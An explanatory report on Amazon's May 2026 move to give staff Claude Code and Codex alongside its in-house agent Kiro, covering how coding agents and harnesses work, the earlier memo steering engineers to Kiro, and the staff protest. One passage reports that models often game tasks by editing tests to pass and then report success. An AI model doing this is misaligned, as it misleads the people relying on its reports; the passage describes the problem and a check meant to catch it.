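# Amazon's May 2026 rollout of Claude Code and Codex to its staff

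## What are Claude Code, Codex and Kiro?

Claude Code, Codex and Kiro are AI coding agents, programs in which a language model reads files, edits code, runs commands and checks the results over many steps, with limited human direction. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of it. Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex, and Amazon makes Kiro. In May 2026 Amazon gave all its corporate employees access to Claude Code and then to Codex, although six months earlier it had told its engineers to prefer Kiro. The three products do much the same work, and Kiro runs largely on Anthropic's models, so engineers who prefer one over another do so mostly because of how it uses its model.

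### How an agent fixes a failing test

Programmers write tests, short programs that check whether a larger program does what it should. When a test fails, somebody has to find the fault and fix it. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example of an agent doing this job. The user asks the agent, in one line, to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts.

The model's first response is a request to run the project's tests. The software around the model runs them and sends back the output, which shows three failures. The model then requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests. After receiving both, it writes an edit to auth.ts and requests another test run. All three tests pass. The model writes a one-sentence report, and the job ends because that response requests no further action. The model has responded four times to a single message from the user.

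Real bugs often take more than one edit. If a test had still failed after the edit, the error message would have been added to the model's input, the model would have used it to produce a second edit, and the tests would have run again. The order of the steps isn't fixed in advance. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, but a question about the code may need only some reading, while a bug fix repeats all three several times. The model can plan as it works or before it starts. Claude Code has a mode in which the model explores the files and proposes a plan without editing anything. Developers who build their own agents on the same loop can cap the number of rounds or the money spent. A cap of two rounds would have stopped the auth.ts job just before the edit.

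The model in a coding agent only produces text, and the software around it reads and changes files. Bolin (2026), who helps build OpenAI's agent, describes how the two interact in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder it is working in and the user's request. It sends the prompt to a server, which breaks the text into tokens, each about a short word or part of one. The trained model then uses those tokens to produce new ones, a step called inference. The output is either a message for the user or a "tool call", which is text requesting an action such as listing the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the software carries out the action, adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs inference again.

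Each round therefore resends everything before it, which raises the cost because companies charge for models by the token. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, which introduced the agent, lists the accompanying model at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, a hypothetical job that begins with a 10,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens per round would send 580,000 input tokens over twenty rounds, costing $1.74. Over forty rounds it would send 1.96 million, costing $5.88, so doubling the rounds more than triples the input cost. Providers reduce this cost with caching, which reuses the computation for any opening stretch of the prompt that has not changed since the last round. The match has to be exact, and Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, so the prompts no longer matched and the saving was lost.

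Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one inference call, counting both input and output. Long jobs can reach this limit because an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. To stay within it, Claude Code, Codex and Kiro replace the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session may get lost when this happens, so a rule such as "leave the database alone" is better kept in a file that the agent loads every time.

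### What autocomplete did before

OpenAI first used the name Codex for a 2021 model that turned plain English into code, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025). That model powered the original GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. The programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, ran the program, read any errors and decided what to try next. Anthropic says an inline assistant has access to only the current file, whereas Claude Code can search a whole project and make matching changes in several files. The larger change, though, is that an agent tests the code itself, without involving the programmer until the end.

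A person still needs to check the agent's finished work. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the agent as handing back something "it believes works". OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Codex* (2025), calls it essential for users to review and validate all agent-generated code by hand before using it. Code can also pass its tests without being correct. Nikhil Swaminathan and Dragos Ilinca of the Kiro team write in *Kiro is generally available* that models often "game" the task by changing the tests instead of fixing the code. An agent that did this with auth.ts would report success in much the same words as one that had found the fault.

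### The model and the harness

Engineers call the software around the model a harness. It provides the tools and standing instructions, assembles the prompt, enforces permissions and carries out the actions the model requests. The model generates the reasoning and the code. The same model can work in many harnesses. GitHub's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 are now generally available* (2025) announced the same two Claude models for Copilot that Anthropic was selling through its own products.

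Kiro's history shows how much difference a harness can make. According to Kiro's *One agent, every surface*, the teams behind its editor, terminal and web versions each built a separate harness, in three different programming languages, and Amazon merged them only in 2026. Until then, the terminal version lacked the editor's workflow of written specifications, and the editor lacked the terminal version's planning mode. Each version shortened long conversations in its own way, so a long session could go differently depending on where the developer had started it. Their rules for permitted commands also used incompatible syntax.

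Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* reported in November 2025 that Kiro relies in large part on Anthropic's technology, but not on Claude Code. According to the launch dates in Kiro's *Available models*, every named model that Kiro added in 2025 was a version of Claude. The first models from other developers arrived in February 2026, and OpenAI's in July. An engineer who tried Kiro and Claude Code side by side in the autumn of 2025 could well have been using the same Claude model in both, in which case the model would not explain a preference for Claude Code.

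Separating the two parts also lets a company choose where the model runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells Amazon Bedrock, a service that customers and Amazon itself use to run models from several companies. A diagram in Re Ferre's *Which Kiro app should I pick?* shows that Kiro reaches its models through Bedrock. Anthropic has offered Claude on Bedrock since before Claude Code existed. Codex has a setting for the address it sends prompts to, and Bolin notes that any service with the right interface will work. A coding tool from another company can therefore, in principle, run with its model on Amazon's own machines.

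### Claude Code

Anthropic released Claude Code as a limited research preview on 24 February 2025 (Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). It ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Anthropic said that in early testing the agent completed tasks in a single pass that would normally take more than 45 minutes by hand, but did not say how often it failed at them. Anthropic made it generally available on 22 May 2025, the day it launched its Claude 4 models (MacRumors, *Claude 4 Debuts with Two New Models Focused on Coding and Reasoning*, 2025). It also connected the agent to two popular families of code editor, VS Code and JetBrains, and let it work in the background on GitHub, the site where many companies and volunteers keep their code.

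Claude Code is now also available in a desktop app, the browser and the chat service Slack, but it still works much as it did in the terminal. The developer starts it in a project folder, describes a job in plain language and watches it work, interrupting to correct it when necessary. It doesn't require a set sequence of documents or approvals. Developers put standing instructions in a text file called CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of every session. Settings determine how often the agent stops to ask for permission. In manual mode, it asks before each file edit and each command. Another mode lets it edit files freely but still makes it ask before most commands. In the newest, automatic mode, a second program reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as risky.

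### Codex

OpenAI retired the 2021 Codex models in March 2023 and reused the name two years later for an agent. Codex CLI, a terminal program with public source code, came out on 16 April 2025. On 16 May, OpenAI added a version that ran in the cloud. A user typed a task into ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, and OpenAI's servers opened an isolated environment with a copy of the project inside. The agent worked there for one to 30 minutes while the user did something else or started more agents on other tasks. It returned its changes with excerpts from its command and test logs so that the user could trace what it had done. The user could then turn the result into a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before it joins the main body of code.

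OpenAI at first cut these environments off from the internet while a task was running, but from 3 June it let users switch access on. It advised early users to give well-defined tasks to several agents at once, and predicted that this kind of delegation would become the normal way to produce good code. Its own engineers mostly used Codex for repetitive work such as renaming things, reorganising code and writing tests.

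By the autumn, cloud agents and terminal agents were no longer clearly distinct. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), from 15 September, described Codex as available in the terminal, the code editor, the browser and on the phone. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025), from 6 October, announced a Slack connection and, of more interest to large employers, controls and usage monitoring for administrators.

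### Kiro

Amazon launched Kiro on 14 July 2025 as an integrated development environment (IDE), a program in which software engineers write, test and compile code (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amazon built it on Code OSS, the open-source base of Microsoft's VS Code, so engineers could carry over their settings from that editor. Unlike Claude Code and Codex CLI, Kiro began as a code editor with a built-in agent.

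Kiro's makers designed it to address a complaint about vibe coding, in which a person prompts a model repeatedly until something works. Vibe coding produces a prototype quickly, but production code, which runs in live products or services, has to meet a higher standard because other people must maintain it and customers depend on it. In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh wrote that a string of prompts leaves the model's assumptions unrecorded and the requirements vague, and that no one can easily tell whether the program meets those requirements.

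Kiro works from a specification, or spec, which the agent drafts and the developer approves before any coding starts. Swaminathan and Singh give the example of an online craft shop and the prompt "Add a review system for products". Kiro first writes requirements, which are short descriptions of what a shopper should be able to do (read, write, filter and rate reviews), each with conditions that the finished feature must meet. It phrases the conditions in a fixed pattern so that somebody can test them, such as "THE System SHALL allow authenticated users to view active car listings", which comes from a different app. It then writes a design that covers the database layout and how data moves through the system. Finally, it lists the tasks in a sensible order, each tied to a requirement and with its own tests. According to the Kiro documentation, current versions keep these in requirements.md,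 design.md and tasks.md.

A failing test can go through the same process. For a bug, the first document sets out what the program does now, what it should do, and what must stay the same, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, argued on the Kiro blog in July 2025 that writing decisions down makes them durable, so that later prompts do not erase them. He connected the idea to Amazon's old habit of drafting a press release for a product before building it.

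Developers have to read three documents, and for a one-line repair, approving them may take longer than making the repair. Those who prefer to direct the work through conversation may find the process cumbersome. Kiro has always had an ordinary chat mode for small jobs, and it now also offers a quick spec that produces all three documents without stopping for approval. Its team was slow to relax the process, though. At launch, developers had to start the tasks one at a time. The team added a button to run them all in January 2026, calling it "the feature we refused to ship (until now)" in the title of the announcement on the Kiro blog.

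Kiro left preview on 17 November 2025. The release added Kiro CLI, a terminal version that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and central billing and access controls for teams. It also added a check meant to catch agents that game their tests. An ordinary test tries one case, such as whether car number 5 appears in a user's list of favourites after that user marks it as one. Kiro takes the general rule from the spec, that this should hold for any user and any car, and generates hundreds or thousands of random cases to look for one that breaks it. Swaminathan and Ilinca call the result evidence, not proof. AWS said that more than 250,000 developers had used Kiro since the preview, a figure that does not separate regular users from people who tried it once.

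### Why employers control which agents their staff use

An agent on an employee's computer can do a good deal of what the employee can do. Anthropic says Claude can do anything the user can do from the command line. The editor and terminal versions of Kiro also use the developer's own shell and credentials, according to the Kiro documentation. At a company whose engineers can change live systems, those credentials may give access to much more than the project folder. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but these copies can't undo a change to a remote database or a release that has already gone out to customers.

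To fix auth.ts, the harness had to send the file's contents to a model, along with the test output and anything else it retrieved for the model. If the model runs on another company's servers, the source code goes there too. Contracts can limit what that company keeps, and OpenAI offers customers an arrangement under which it does not store their data, but an employer needs to have such a contract in place before its engineers send any prompts.

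Permission rules help only if the harness applies them properly. Before Kiro merged its three harnesses, a developer who wanted to stop the agent from reading a password file had to block access separately for every tool that could read files. If the developer missed one, the agent could still use that tool to read the file. Codex restricts the commands it runs through its own shell tool, but Bolin notes that those limits don't cover tools that users connect from elsewhere, which must supply their own. A security team that has examined one agent therefore knows rather little about another, even if both use the same model.

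All three makers give employers some control over how staff use the tools. Anthropic lets an organisation set permission rules for all its Claude Code users, and OpenAI lets administrators restrict the environments in which Codex works. Companies that use Kiro can push restrictions to their employees' machines and choose which models appear in the menu.

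## What did Amazon change in May 2026?

In the first week of May 2026, Jim Haughwout, Amazon's vice president of Software Builder Experience, told staff in an internal note that they could use Claude Code immediately and Codex from 12 May. Until then, engineers had needed formal approval to use Claude Code on production code, and Amazon had told them in October 2025 not to use Codex at all. The only technical condition was that both tools run through Bedrock. Amazon also kept Kiro.

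### The note and its date

Business Insider obtained the note and published parts of it. "We are expanding the agentic AI tools available to you," Haughwout told employees, adding that the aim was to help them invent more for customers and that both tools would be easy to install. According to The Technology Express' *Amazon Expands Claude Code and Codex Access to Employees*, Claude Code was already available across the company when Haughwout wrote the note, so only Codex had a start date.

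Haughwout probably sent the note between 4 and 7 May. Tangermann, in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, an article for the technology site Futurism, wrote that Codex would follow "next week". Since 12 May was a Tuesday, that puts the announcement in the week beginning Monday 4 May. By Thursday 7 May, Orosz (2026) had reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry, that Amazon had allowed both tools.

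Nearly everything the public knows about the note comes from Business Insider. Futurism retold its report, and the discussion site Slashdot then copied Futurism, so neither provides independent confirmation. Amazon has confirmed the decision to offer the tools, but the wording of the note and the start date for Codex come only from the leaked text. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company was "standardizing" access to the tools. After Futurism's article appeared, a spokesperson added that, with Claude Code and Codex both running on AWS, "we are making additional tools available as well".

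### Did Codex arrive on time?

The reports of the note all described 12 May as a future date, so they can't confirm whether employees received Codex that day. The timetable for AWS customers makes the date plausible. At the end of April, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI had put Codex and its newest models on Bedrock in a limited preview, and that all AWS customers could expect access within weeks. AWS's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026) announced the general release at the start of June.

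On 12 May, Amazon was planning to give Codex to its whole corporate staff. A version that ran on Bedrock existed, but AWS was still about three weeks from offering it to every customer. Claude Code may have come first because Claude was already on Bedrock, whereas Amazon could hardly have offered Codex on the same terms before the April preview.

### The rules before and after

| Tool | Before May 2026 | After the note |
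|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Production use required formal approval | Available at once, with no separate approval |
| Codex | "Do Not Use" label from October 2025 | Available from 12 May |
| Kiro | Amazon's recommended tool | No reported change |
| Other outside tools, such as Cursor | No plans to support additional ones | No reported change |

The earlier rules came from more than one document, including a November 2025 memo in which Amazon said it would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but did not plan to support more. Amazon did not explain what that meant for each product. Reuters wrote only that the guidance "would seem to preclude" Codex, Claude Code and Cursor, a coding tool from a startup of the same name. Claude Code's status was especially unclear because Amazon had briefly labelled it "Do Not Use", then dropped the label after a reporter asked about it.

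TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*, which also drew on Business Insider, reported that by February 2026 teams needed formal approval to use outside AI tools for production code or live products. Under that rule, a team in charge of Amazon's checkout page, for example, could have tried Claude Code on an experimental version of the page, but would have needed approval before letting it edit the code that processes real orders.

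The May note removed that step. The spokesperson said that standardised access meant teams no longer needed separate approvals, and none of the reports mentions an exception for production code. Teams also no longer had to set up the tools themselves or plan capacity, which means estimating how much they will use a model and making sure that much is available. The simpler process may matter as much as the permission for teams that only wanted to try a tool. In February, such a team might have decided that the paperwork and preparation were too much trouble, even if it could have won approval.

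The approvals that Amazon ended were for using a tool. An engineer who writes a change with Claude Code may still need a colleague to review it before it reaches customers, and the accounts of the note describe no change to that review.

The change was more abrupt for Codex. Amazon assessed it for roughly six months, then told engineers in October 2025 not to use it. Seven months later, Haughwout gave a date on which every corporate employee could have it.

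No benefit was reported for engineers who preferred another outside tool. Haughwout named two products, and Amazon has not said it would now support outside tools in general, so an engineer who wanted Cursor may have been in the same position in June as in April.

### Who could use the tools

Reports differ on who received access. Business Insider and The Technology Express referred to all corporate employees, while Haughwout's note referred to "all Amazon builders". Orosz referred to engineers, and Slashdot's *Amazon Relents, Lets its Programmers Use OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude* referred to programmers.

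"Builder" is Amazon's own word, and it isn't clear exactly who it covers. The November memo addressed "our builder community" in a request for help improving Kiro, and the spokesperson said in May that "our builders" were using Kiro for coding with agents. Both uses suggest people who make software, as does Haughwout's job. According to *Jim Haughwout*, a short biography on AWS's blog, he is responsible for the tools, training and best practices that "tens of thousands of engineers" use to build and run Amazon's software.

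The broader reading of who may install the tools is still the better one. Business Insider, which had the note, took it to cover all of Amazon's corporate employees, meaning its office staff and not its far more numerous warehouse workers. The narrower descriptions cover the people whom the old rule had held back and who are most likely to use a coding agent at work. They don't contradict the broader reading, since Amazon's engineers are corporate employees too. A product manager or a financial analyst could now install Claude Code as well, but Amazon has not said how many such people it expects to do so, so the number of employees with access is a poor guide to the number who use the tools.

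### How the press described the change

Orosz said that Amazon had "banned other AI coding tools" and that the ban "is now lifted". This is mostly accurate for Codex, because "Do Not Use" was effectively a ban and none of the coverage mentions Amazon withdrawing the label before May. "Banned" is too strong for Claude Code, which Amazon allowed in production with approval, and the restriction that TechRepublic described did not extend to experiments. Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*, from February, more accurately described policies that "steer" engineers towards Kiro for production work. Still, a slow approval process could have felt much like a ban to an engineer who worked only on production code.

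Futurism went further in the first version of Tangermann's article, *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn't Good Enough*, which described Amazon as "officially throwing in the towel". The site later changed the headline to one about employees who would not stop asking for Claude. The revised text said that Amazon had "succumbed" to its employees' calls, although the photo caption kept the old phrase. The site also removed a claim that Amazon had admitted to outages connected with AI-generated code, and noted instead that the company disputed such reports.

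The first version's wording had already spread by then. Slashdot's post of 10 May reproduced the sentence about the towel. That phrase was Futurism's own, but the sentence opens with "As Business Insider reports", so a reader could easily conclude that Business Insider had found Amazon giving up on Kiro, or that Amazon had announced it.

The published parts of Haughwout's note don't say that Kiro fell short. He wrote of adding tools, did not compare Kiro with them, and is not reported to have withdrawn Amazon's November recommendation of it. The spokesperson told Business Insider that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and that 83% of engineers used it. Tangermann conceded that the decision was "not a complete capitulation", since both outside tools would run on Bedrock, but thought it felt like an admission that Kiro fell short of its competitors. That is an inference from Amazon's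 decision and the earlier complaints, and Haughwout's text neither confirms it nor rules it out. It may well be correct, because a company whose engineers were content with its own agent would have had less reason to offer them two others.

The Technology Express called the change a reversal, and was right on the main point. Amazon had said in November that it did not plan to support additional outside tools, and in May it began to support two. But the article overstated the earlier restrictions by describing engineers as limited to Kiro, since Amazon had promised in its November memo to keep supporting outside tools already in use. Haughwout's word, "expanding", is accurate about what employees gained, but it leaves out that Amazon had been restricting the same two products until that week.

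## Why did Amazon steer its engineers to Kiro in November 2025?

Amazon's leaders said they were steering engineers to Kiro because feedback from staff would improve it and because it would do more than any other tool to make those staff productive. Amazon was also trying to sell Kiro. It had taken the product out of preview about a week before the memo, and about a week after the memo the head of AWS told a customer conference that the whole company had adopted it.

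### The memo

Two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, signed the memo, which Amazon posted on its internal news site. DeSantis ran utility computing at AWS, the division that sells Kiro. Treadwell ran eCommerce Foundation, which builds software for Amazon's online shops. The policy so had the support of both the business that sold Kiro and one whose engineers would have to use it. Reuters broke the story on 24 November, according to *Amazon Urges Staff to Use In-House Kiro Over Rival AI Coding Tools* (botbeat, 2025), and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed that the memo was genuine.

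DeSantis and Treadwell called Kiro "our recommended AI-native development tool for Amazon". They promised that Amazon would keep supporting existing outside tools but said it would not add more. They also asked engineers for help, writing that engineers had a critical role in shaping Amazon's products and that the company used their feedback "to aggressively improve them".

Amazon may also have recommended Kiro to settle which of its own competing products engineers should use. They had earlier relied on Amazon Q Developer, a chatbot that helps to write code, according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Some also had an internal assistant called Cedric.

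### Cursor, Codex and Claude Code before the memo

Amazon had been more open to outside tools earlier in the year. In June 2025, Business Insider's *Amazon is in talks to roll out AI coding assistant Cursor internally* described discussions that began because employees kept asking for Cursor. They had set up a popular Slack channel about it. A human resources manager was optimistic that Amazon could adopt the tool if the security concerns were resolved. Five months later, DeSantis and Treadwell stopped adding to the list of supported tools, and Reuters listed Cursor among the tools that seemed to be excluded.

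Amazon labeled Codex "Do Not Use" in October after a six-month assessment, which probably began almost as soon as the product existed, since OpenAI released Codex CLI in April. OpenAI changed Codex a great deal during those six months. Amazon's reasons for the label are not public. It may have found a security fault, disliked a contract term, or simply preferred not to depend on a competitor.

A security fault is a less likely explanation for the label that Amazon briefly gave Claude Code. If Amazon had found a serious fault, it would probably not have dropped its warning because of a press inquiry. The label could have been a clerical mistake, or Amazon could have been embarrassed to blacklist a product from a company in which it had invested about $8 billion.

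Other evidence also suggests security was not the main objection. According to dev.ua's *Amazon engineers are outraged*, a summary of a February 2026 Business Insider report, internal documents once described Claude Code as cleared by Amazon's security and legal departments for use at work. Employees said this wording was later removed. Amazon may have had a good reason, since a tool can pass a review for one purpose and fail it for another, but some employees were frustrated that nobody explained the change.

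### Was it a ban?

The memo was ambiguous for engineers already using Claude Code in November. "Existing tools in use today" might have meant only the tools Amazon had formally approved, or anything a team had already installed. "Support" was also unclear. In a large company it usually means paying for licences, connecting a tool to internal systems and helping people when it breaks, and a company can decline to do all that without forbidding the tool. Reuters wrote only that Amazon "suggested" its engineers avoid outside tools. The position was clear only for Codex, because of the October label.

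Other outlets described the memo less carefully. The People Matters headline *Amazon memo reveals push for employees to use only Kiro* contradicts its own article, which correctly reports that Amazon would keep supporting some outside tools. botbeat tagged its summary with a label that called the memo a ban. In February 2026, Liang and Chen wrote in *Amazon's AI sovereignty push sparks internal clash over Claude ban* that Amazon had "officially banned" Claude Code among its engineering teams and mandated "a full shift" to its own system.

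Business Insider's *Amazon limits on Claude Code frustrate employees* describes guidance, limited to production code, that "encourages" engineers to use Kiro over non-approved outside tools. A spokesperson said that there was no explicit ban, that Amazon applied "stricter requirements" to tools for production code, and that teams could apply for exceptions. The Times of India's *Amazon does not allow employees to use the AI tool* quotes this denial, although its headline implies a ban. The denial deserves some caution because a company would naturally avoid the word "ban" and the spokesperson did not say how often Amazon approved exceptions.

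Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, added to the confusion on 2 December at re:Invent, AWS's annual customer conference. According to DEV Community's transcript, he said that "all of Amazon decided to standardize on Kiro as our official AI development environment". "Official" is stronger than "recommended", and Garman didn't mention the outside tools that Amazon had promised to keep supporting. Someone who knew only the speech could reasonably have thought that Kiro was compulsory.

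### The reasons Amazon gave

DeSantis and Treadwell wanted feedback on Kiro from Amazon's own engineers. Software companies call using their own products "dogfooding", from the phrase "eating your own dog food". Amazon's engineers work on very large and often old bodies of code, so they run into problems that a hobbyist building a small app would not, and they can report them to colleagues instead of to a supplier.

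Garman said in his speech that an Amazon team had expected a large rebuilding project to take 30 developers 18 months, but six people finished it in 76 days using Kiro. At first they gave the agent small tasks and checked each result. They then found that they could set it broader goals and run several tasks at once. After that, the people held up the work, because agents kept stopping to wait for them. The team saw in its records that work stopped whenever everyone was asleep. AWS responded with an agent meant to work for hours or days without supervision, and Amazon credits its own development teams with the ideas behind it.

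The story is good evidence that a company can improve a product by using it, but weaker evidence for discouraging the alternatives, because Amazon was already getting useful lessons from its teams before it asked anyone to give up other tools. Garman said he had been telling customers about the project for a month or so, so the team had finished it before the memo appeared. The Kiro team was also already using Kiro to build Kiro. Its engineering director, Amit Patel, told GeekWire that one engineer had used it to prototype a notification feature in a day and finish it in another day and a half, compared with an estimate of four weeks.

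Garman gave productivity as the reason. He said Amazon had looked at "all of the tools out there in the market" and concluded that committing further to Kiro was the best way to make its developers faster. In February the spokesperson likewise cited "incredible improvements in efficiency and delivery from Kiro". Neither compared Kiro's results with those of Claude Code or Codex. Garman's example compared a team using Kiro with an estimate for a team working the old way, so it supports using a coding agent but can't show which one Amazon should have chosen.

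### The reasons others inferred

Garman used the engineers' adoption of Kiro to help sell it, though Amazon did not say that this was why it wanted them to use it. He offered qualifying startups a free year of Kiro for up to 100 people, announced that Amazon had standardised on it, and told the audience that "many of you all are rapidly doing the same". The commentary site Reframed took the announcement as a signal to business customers that AWS relied on its own product, and called the whole presentation "deeply self-interested".

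Amazon was under commercial pressure. GeekWire cites a forecast from the research company Gartner that 90% of software engineers in large organisations would use AI code assistants by 2028, up from less than 14% in early 2024. Investors had just valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion, and Reuters wrote that Amazon was fighting a reputation for trailing its rivals in AI. Amazon's salespeople would have struggled to explain to customers why the company's own engineers preferred another company's tool.

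Secrecy is another plausible motive. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Amazon Tells Its Engineers* (2025) asked why Amazon should give its code and feedback to competitors. This argument was stronger against Codex than against Claude Code, because Claude's models already ran on Bedrock and Codex did not. Another commenter, who described enforcing a similar policy at a different employer, said that employer had recently let all staff use one outside tool after getting a guarantee that nothing they entered could appear elsewhere.

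A company that settles on one agent also has less to secure and support. Its security team examines one harness, writes one set of permission rules and tracks one set of updates, and its trainers teach one product. Amazon came closest to giving this reason when its spokesperson mentioned stricter requirements for production code. Settling on Kiro saved less work than it might have, because Kiro's editor and terminal versions were still separate harnesses in 2025 and Amazon had promised to keep supporting existing outside tools.

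### The case against

If engineers can't choose their tools freely, Kiro's use stays high whatever they think of it, so its makers can't rely on a fall in use to alert them to problems. One Slashdot reader joked that Amazon orders its developers to use a tool, advertises the resulting usage figures and sells the tool to customers who believe them. During the protests of early 2026, an Amazon employee made the same point seriously, arguing that if Kiro could not compete on its merits, it would survive only through coercion.

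Reluctant users' complaints can force a product's makers to improve it, as defenders of dogfooding argue, but only if someone can act on them. Patel described the Kiro team as a "two-pizza team", Amazon's term for a group small enough for two pizzas to feed. Tens of thousands of engineers could produce far more complaints than such a team could handle, and most of those engineers could not fix the faults themselves because they worked elsewhere in the company.

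The other drawback of steering engineers to Kiro is that it could slow their ordinary work. Engineers who build Kiro learn from using it even when it performs badly, but those who maintain Amazon's checkout page mainly need the page to work, so a worse tool only hinders them. Some of Amazon's engineers thought Claude Code was better than Kiro for certain tasks. If it was even slightly better, the loss could have been large. For example, if a better agent would have saved 20,000 engineers 15 minutes a day each, Amazon was giving up 5,000 hours of work a day.

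A company whose staff use only its own tool may also fall behind without noticing, because they no longer see what rival products can do. One Slashdot reader suggested, as a compromise, that engineers try many tools on prototypes and bring the best ideas back to the in-house product. Amazon's rules left some room for this, since they did not restrict experiments.

### When Amazon moved to its own databases

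Amazon had already replaced a rival's product with its own on a much larger scale. For years its shops kept their records in databases from Oracle, even though AWS sold its own databases and competed with Oracle in cloud computing. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, liked to boast that Amazon relied on Oracle. Amazon set out to leave Oracle by 2020. CRN's *Amazon’s Fulfillment Unit Flips The Off Switch On Oracle Database* describes such migrations as a point of pride for AWS and potentially "fraught".

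One of them went badly on 16 July 2018, during Prime Day, Amazon's annual sale. A warehouse in Ohio had moved from Oracle to AWS's Aurora PostgreSQL database. According to CRN's *Amazon's Move Off Oracle Led To Thousands Of Delayed Deliveries*, which draws on reporting by CNBC, a 25-page internal report found that Aurora could not "handle the pressure". The database slowed down and at times stopped. Business Insider's *A huge Amazon warehouse Prime Day outage* puts the damage at 15,000 delayed packages and $90,000 in wasted labour, not counting the hours engineers spent finding the fault. In CNBC's *Amazon's Move Off Oracle Caused Prime Day Outage In One Major Warehouse* (2018), Matt Caesar, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said that with Oracle the outage might well not have happened, and Amazon could probably have diagnosed it sooner.

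Amazon continued the migration, and in October 2019 Jeff Barr, AWS's chief evangelist, announced that the consumer business had turned off its last Oracle database. CIO Dive reports that more than 100 teams moved 75 petabytes of data (75 million gigabytes) out of about 7,500 databases. Barr wrote that the migrations involved "little or no downtime". That may be true of the switch itself, but the Ohio warehouse failed after it had switched. Amazon did leave some third-party applications on Oracle because they depended on it too closely, according to Barr's announcement, which is quoted in DT Next's *Amazon's consumer business fully sheds Oracle, moves on AWS*.

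AWS gained a strong sales argument. TechTarget's *Amazon wraps Oracle to AWS migration, looks to poach workloads* describes the project as a calling card for winning companies' most critical systems, since customers worried about whether AWS databases could cope now had Amazon's own shops as an example. Even the Ohio failure had some value to AWS, because it produced a detailed account of how Aurora behaved under extreme load, which an outside customer might never have shared.

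Amazon had a weaker case for requiring Kiro than for leaving Oracle. Leaving Oracle ended its dependence on a rival's databases, but an engineer who gave up Claude Code for Kiro was probably still using Anthropic's models. Any harm from the switch was also harder to see. When the database failed in Ohio, Amazon could count the late packages and trace the cause. If Kiro was somewhat worse than Claude Code, each engineer lost a little time on each job and nobody recorded it, so Amazon was most likely to hear about the problem from its engineers.

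## Why did Amazon change course?

In February 2026, Business Insider reported that about 1,500 Amazon employees had endorsed the formal adoption of Claude Code in one internal forum thread. Amazon turned them down, but three months later it gave them both Claude Code and Codex. It has never said why. Judging by the dates, the best explanation is that OpenAI's models and Codex reached Bedrock at the end of April, so Amazon had to revisit its rules on Codex while its engineers, including some who sold Bedrock, were already complaining about its rules on Claude Code.

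### The protest of February 2026

The most awkward complaint came from engineers who help to sell Bedrock. AWS offered Claude Code to customers through Bedrock, but these engineers needed formal approval to use it on production code. One wrote that customers would ask why they should trust "a tool that we did not approve for internal use". According to dev.ua, a sales engineer said that Amazon wanted as many customers as possible to use Claude Code through Bedrock, so staff had to be able to use it, demonstrate it and build with it. Corporate customers also want to know how an agent behaves in a large, old codebase, and someone who has tried it only on experiments can't tell them much.

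Other engineers argued that Claude Code was far better than Kiro and warned that pushing a weaker tool on them could slow their own development work.

It's hard to say how much of Amazon's staff the protest represented. If Amazon had 50,000 engineers, for example, the 1,500 who endorsed the thread would be 3% of them. But only people who saw the thread could endorse it, and some who agreed may not have wanted their colleagues to see them oppose a policy from two senior vice presidents.

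An Amazon spokesperson denied that the company had banned Claude Code and said it had "a strong strategic partnership with Anthropic". The spokesperson also said that Kiro was gaining customers quickly and that Amazon wanted all its employees to benefit from it, then repeated almost word for word the November statement about not supporting additional outside tools. Amazon was therefore still publicly defending the policy about twelve weeks before dropping it.

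### Pressure from staff

Amazon had already discussed adopting another coding tool, Cursor, in 2025 because staff kept asking for it. Tangermann interprets the May decision similarly, writing that Amazon had "succumbed to growing calls" for both Codex and Claude. This explanation best fits Claude Code, since Amazon gave the people in the February thread roughly what they had asked for.

This explanation works less well for Codex. The thread was about Claude Code, and the reports of the protest don't describe a similar campaign for OpenAI's agent. Tangermann mentions calls for both tools but gives no figure or example for Codex. Cursor's absence from Haughwout's note also weakens the explanation, since employees had asked for Cursor first.

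The complaints probably made Amazon more willing to change its rules but didn't determine when it did so. Claude Code could already run on Bedrock in February, so Amazon could have approved it then and ended most of the protest, but it restated its policy instead. Coverage of the May note doesn't mention any second, larger protest in April that might account for the change.

### Credibility with Bedrock customers

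AWS had been encouraging other companies to adopt Claude Code while Amazon restricted its own staff's use of it. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Claude Code deployment patterns and best practices with Amazon Bedrock* (2025) reproduces an AWS guide dated 20 November 2025, four days before Reuters revealed the Kiro memo. In it, AWS recommended a "proven" set-up that a company could deploy in hours, with secure logins, records of who used the tool, and ways to monitor cost and productivity. A customer who read the guide and then the Reuters story could reasonably have wondered why Amazon didn't follow its own advice.

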